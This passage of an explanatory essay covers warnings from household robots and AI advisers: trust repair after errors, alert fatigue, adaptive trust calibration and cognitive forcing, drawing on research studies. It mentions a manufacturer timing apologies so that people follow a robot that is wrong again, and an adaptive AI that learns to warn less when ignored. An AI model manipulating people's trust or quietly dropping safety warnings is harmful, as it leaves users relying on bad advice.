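After the three messages that worked, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had never gone astray. The empty bubble made no significant difference, so the words mattered, not just the movement on the screen. Robinette and colleagues suspect that people discount a promise about "next time" because there may not be one. When they compared early and late messages directly, the difference was significant for the promise but not for the apology. The six groups were small, with 25 to 41 people each.

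The researchers analyzed 319 of the 450 valid submissions, dropping the 29% that failed a question about what the robot had said. The two groups without a bubble had no message to miss, so the dropped people probably came from the other six groups, where they would make up about four in ten participants. The results therefore describe people who took in the message, which many people in a real kitchen wouldn't do.

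The most troubling message in the table is "This exit is closer," because the exit was about as far away as the other one and participants did not check. The promise and the apology also gave no evidence that the robot now knew the way. A message has the most influence when the person is choosing, and it can raise misplaced trust as easily as lower it. A manufacturer trying to win back customers after a mistake could learn from this experiment to delay the apology until their next question, and they would then follow the robot's answer even if it was wrong again.

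A robot can give a warning at the same moment. If it misread a label last week, then the next time someone asks about a cleaner, it could say, "I got a label wrong last week, so please read me the ingredients." This also admits an error, but it gives the person something to check.

For a physical robot, warning people is probably more important than repairing their trust. The robot lost most of its followers after the simulated detour, whereas everyone in the smoke-filled corridor followed a robot that had got lost and had not apologized. If people near a physical robot forgive its errors that readily, there is little trust to repair.

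A robot should also avoid warning people before the moment of choice. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, hospital doctors described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they had opened the chart with a specific goal and the alert concerned something else. A warning about mixing cleaners probably works better when someone reaches for the second bottle than when they walk into the bathroom. The robot's camera has to detect that reach, which is harder than detecting that someone has come in.

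### Why people stop listening

Habituation means that people respond less and less to a signal because they have met it so often, even if it is always accurate. In the cry-wolf effect, they respond less because of false alarms. A designer can counter habituation by changing how a warning looks or sounds, or by no longer using it, but only a better detector or a higher threshold reduces false alarms.

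Hospitals have the most field data, because prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact and records how they respond. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled such studies and found that doctors overrode about 80% of the alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. Their paper has not yet passed peer review. An earlier, smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

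Overriding an alert is not always a mistake. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital and found that doctors overrode 92% of them. The two most common reasons, that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, accounted for 60% of the overrides. Those doctors may have taken the advice without cancelling the drug, or may have clicked whichever reason closed the window fastest. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90% across studies. Only five of their 44 studies looked at what happened to patients, so the harm done by ignored alerts is largely unknown.

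Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, investigated what drives the overrides. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received over 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how many reminders they accepted, but the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year.

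If the first relationship is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the acceptance rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with a fifth, the clinician accepts fewer than 0.5 per visit. The relationship may not be fully causal, since clinicians who receive many reminders may also have the patients for whom those reminders are least useful.

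Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no plain habituation, as acceptance did not decline over the months. But they also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Time may therefore matter less than whether the alert tells the doctor anything new.

People can keep heeding a very specific alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about ibuprofen-like painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96% of the rest. People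 at home are probably also more likely to dismiss a robot's warning about a ladder that has held them many times.

### False alarms in the cockpit and the control room

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task that resembled flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the researchers made the warnings more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the flying task. They seem to have shifted their attention to flying, where it was still useful.

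*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts that warned working air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the same aircraft on radar.

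This difference matters for a household robot. Controllers could check each alert against their own view of the traffic, so past false alarms hardly affected them. Someone whose robot warns of a gas leak or a dangerous rhythm in their breathing usually can't check, and can judge the warning only by how often earlier ones were right. With the detector described earlier, about one alarm in 22 would be real, so a household that had sat through 21 false ones would have good reason to doubt the next. The cry-wolf effect is then a sensible response to an unreliable alarm, so a more striking voice would not overcome it for long.

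### How much of this applies at home

Doctors usually have more information about the drug than the alert contains, so many of their overrides are justified, while people at home often have less information than the robot. But a doctor can dismiss an alert with one click, whereas a spoken warning is harder to skip and more annoying to hear again. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a systematic review, found that prescribers accepted interruptive alerts least often, and a robot that speaks unprompted always interrupts.

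If every answer carried a disclaimer, the household described earlier, with its 7,300 interactions a year, would hear more warnings than a typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study received in reminders and drug alerts combined. Todkar notes that people may come to treat a warning that accompanies every output, whatever its risk, as routine background text. Families can also disable or avoid the warnings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of body-worn sensors, describes nurses who deliberately did this with alarms after finding the fatigue unsustainable.

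The closest test with ordinary users is *Safety Nudges* (2026), in which people who already used ChatGPT or Claude installed a browser extension that warned them of risks during their chats. The researchers recommend putting serious concerns first, limiting redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. They also say longer trials are needed to find out whether people keep paying attention after the novelty wears off. User control has a weakness in a robot that gives safety advice, because the people who trust it most will see the least reason to leave the warnings on. A manufacturer could let owners reduce warnings about recipes but not about poisons.

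### Warning people only when they rely too much

A robot can save its warnings for people who appear to need them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, worked out how a system might recognise such people from their behaviour. They say that someone overtrusts a system when two things are true at once:

overtrust = (the person thinks the system is better at the task than they are) and (the person is actually better)

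The system cannot read the first condition directly, but the person's choice reveals it, because people normally hand over a task when they think the system will do it better. The designer has to estimate the second from knowledge of the system's sensors and of how well people do the task. Suppose someone keeps asking a robot that cannot smell whether leftovers are still good. The method would work like this:

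1. Each time, the robot notes whether the person took its word or sniffed the food.
2. It compares its own chance of being right, say 60%, with the person's, say 85%.
3. If the person took its word although their own nose was the better judge, it sets a flag.
4. If the current decision has a flag and so does at least one of the previous two, it speaks up: "You'd probably do better to smell it yourself."

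Okamura and Yamada tested the rule with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone decide or inspected the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, and 50% of the time after that. A gauge on the screen showed its current reliability throughout. Of the 194 people who started, 116 got far enough to be included in the analysis. Four of the five groups received a warning whenever the rule detected overtrust.

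| Warning | Inspected the road themselves, good → bad weather | Correct results in bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% → 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% → 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% → 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea." | 17% → 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% → 37% | 62% |

People who saw only the gauge kept trusting the drone in the storm, although the gauge showed that the drone had become unreliable. The written sentence worked best, perhaps because it mentioned the choice, while the other signals only indicated that something was wrong. Participants who inspected the road themselves in bad weather were right about 86% of the time, so people relying on the drone had much to gain by switching. Even so, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the sentence group became significantly better than the group without warnings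 at telling damaged road from sound road.

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports a second drone experiment, with 70 people, that used the same sentence for both overtrust and undertrust. Some participants met good weather, then a storm, then good weather again. Those who got the sentence did 19% of inspections themselves before the storm, 50% during it and 22% after it. Among those who didn't, the share hardly changed. As people adjusted, the sentence appeared less often, falling from 48% of checkpoints early in the storm to 19% a little later. A warning that stops when people change their behaviour gives them less chance to get used to it than a fixed disclaimer does.

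Three features of the method limit its use for safety advice. The researchers set the drone's reliability, whereas a robot would have to estimate its own, which is difficult for the reasons described earlier. Neither experiment included a group that saw the sentence at random or at every checkpoint, so they do not show that the detection rule adds anything to the sentence itself. The rule also needs at least two flagged decisions before it acts. That delay can be harmless when the verdicts are about potholes, but a single wrong verdict about limescale remover may injure someone. For dangerous questions, the robot has to warn the person the first time, before it has observed their behaviour.

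### Predicting what a warning will do

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, built a system called Pred-RC that forecasts the effect of a cue before showing it. They had spoken cues in mind, since a robot that reports its confidence before every task would soon annoy people. Pred-RC needs three numbers for each task: the chance that the AI will succeed (p), the chance that the person will rely on it after seeing the cue, and the chance that they will rely on it without the cue. It then compares two gaps:

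gap with cue = |chance of relying with cue − p|

gap without cue = |chance of relying without cue − p|

Pred-RC compares the AI's chance of success with the predicted probability that the person will rely on it. It shows the AI's confidence as a cue if doing so would narrow the gap between the two by more than a set threshold. A higher threshold means fewer cues. In one test case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. Pred-RC predicted a 65.7% probability that the participant would rely on the AI after seeing its confidence, and 34.9% without seeing it. The cue would shrink the gap from about 50 points to 20, so Pred-RC showed it, and the participant correctly let the AI do the task.

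The predictions come from a neural network that takes in which tasks the person handed to the AI, which cues they saw and how the AI did. Fukuchi and Yamada trained it on 151 people who each read 60 distorted images of letters and digits, typing the characters themselves or leaving them to an AI that got half of them right. Cues appeared at random. The network predicted people's choices with about 82% accuracy.

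In the main test, 52 new participants did the same task with Pred-RC choosing the cues. People given random cues had made worse decisions when they received fewer of them, but with Pred-RC, reducing the number of cues had little effect on decisions. The random-cue group came from the earlier training data, so the two groups were not tested at the same time, and the only stake was a small payment.

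Fukuchi and Yamada also describe a case in which the network failed. One participant watched the AI get three images wrong in a row and stopped using it. On the fifth image, which the AI would have read correctly, the network still predicted a 96% chance of reliance with or without a cue, so it gave no cue. The researchers think it had learned to associate that style of image with trust and gave too little weight to what this person had just seen. A household robot could make the same error after frightening someone with one bad answer, by predicting that they still trust it as most people would.

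Pred-RC's target is questionable for safety advice. The method tries to make the chance that a person relies on an AI equal to the AI's chance of success, so for an AI that is right 85% of the time, it aims for people to rely on it 85% of the time. But a person who would be right only half the time alone should always rely on that AI, and one who would be right 95% of the time never should. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores the person's own ability. It also gives the same weight to a misread image and a fatal mixture of cleaners, though a designer could multiply each gap between reliance and success by the harm at stake.

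### A robot that learns to keep quiet

Adaptive systems can also learn to ask for help too rarely when people ignore their requests. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people label photographs with an AI that asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold. The threshold started at 50%. It dropped by five points when the AI asked and the person did not help, and rose by five when the person stepped in unasked.

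This keeps the AI from interrupting its partner too often, which is reasonable in a photo-labelling game. With safety warnings it would be counterproductive, because a person who ignored two warnings about a ladder would then get fewer of them. The problem also arises outside games. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes hospital software that learns each prescriber's responses in order to suppress alerts. A robot should reduce its warnings when the person starts checking for themselves. If the person merely stops responding, it should change the warning or bring in somebody else.

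Warmsley and colleagues' main comparison shows how much all these methods depend on the AI's confidence estimate. Participants worked with two AIs, both right 80% of the time. The first took its confidence directly from the probability it gave to its chosen label, and the second used a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct. In the first round of 50 photographs, people let through 4.75 errors on average with the first AI and 2.37 with the second. They also took over needlessly 9.37 times with the first and 4.1 times with the second. The participants were 16 engineers and scientists at the company that built the system, and they saw their results in a running score after every photograph, which people using a robot at home won't have.

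### Making people think first

All the methods above let the person act at once. Designers can slow them down with cognitive forcing, in which the interface requires some mental effort before the person can accept the advice. The person may have to state their own view first, wait before the answer appears, or confirm what they are about to do.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI advice accompanied by explanations with three forms of forcing, in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs made participants decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. Yazan and colleagues later found that some people check everything a chatbot tells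 them and others check nothing, which suggests the same divide.

More recent experiments make the first of these forms look weaker. In both the chatbot study by Jones and colleagues and Holbrook's drone task, people gave their own answer before hearing the machine's, and many still changed it to follow bad advice. Forming an opinion first offers little protection if the person is unsure of it and thinks the machine knows better.

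Withholding the conclusion may reduce overtrust more. In the logic test by Bo and colleagues, people who had to work out the answer from the AI's arguments followed less of the wrong advice, but also less of the right advice. If a robot made people do this, and the same rates held with one answer in ten wrong, the harm prevented would equal the harm added when following a wrong answer is nearly four times as harmful as ignoring a right one. The improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was not statistically significant, so this is a rough guide at best.

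Effort alone does not make people careful. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions gave people more work but led them to check the reply less. Their effort went entirely into describing what they wanted rather than asking whether the answer was right. A robot's forcing question should therefore be about the hazard. "What does the label say it contains?" makes the person look at the bottle, while "Would you like a quick clean or a deep clean?" only makes the robot seem thorough.

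Asking for confirmation is probably the form of interruption that loses its effect fastest. Hospital software often makes doctors give a reason before they override an alert, and the review of alert design found no sign that this made them accept more alerts. At home, people would soon answer "Are you sure?" with an automatic yes. They would take longer to start answering automatically if the robot asked for something that changes each time, such as the name on the bottle.

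### When seconds count

Every form of friction also delays people who would have followed good advice. Suppose a robot is wrong 10% of the time, a pause makes 20% of people reject wrong advice without making anyone reject right advice, and a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, as in the earlier examples. The pause prevents an average of 2 units of harm per question, so it is worth having only if the delay does less harm than that.

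A ten-second delay doesn't matter to someone about to climb an old ladder, but it would use up a third of the 30 seconds people had to find an exit in Robinette's simulated fire. A robot shouldn't ask someone with drain cleaner in their eye for their own opinion before giving advice.

The robot can often avoid the conflict by waiting until after the first safe step to slow the person down. It tells the person to get their eye under the tap and keep it there, and only then asks which product got into it. If they want to put something other than water in the eye, the robot should make them stop and read the label aloud. A person bleeding from the forearm should press on the wound at once, but the robot can insist that they pause before pulling out a piece of glass.

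A robot in the room can also slow an action down physically, which a screen cannot do. If someone asks it to fetch the limescale remover, it can bring the bottle with the warning label facing them, or leave it on the shelf and explain why. This takes a few seconds and needs no answer from the person, but people will soon get rid of a robot that refuses to hand over a bottle they want.
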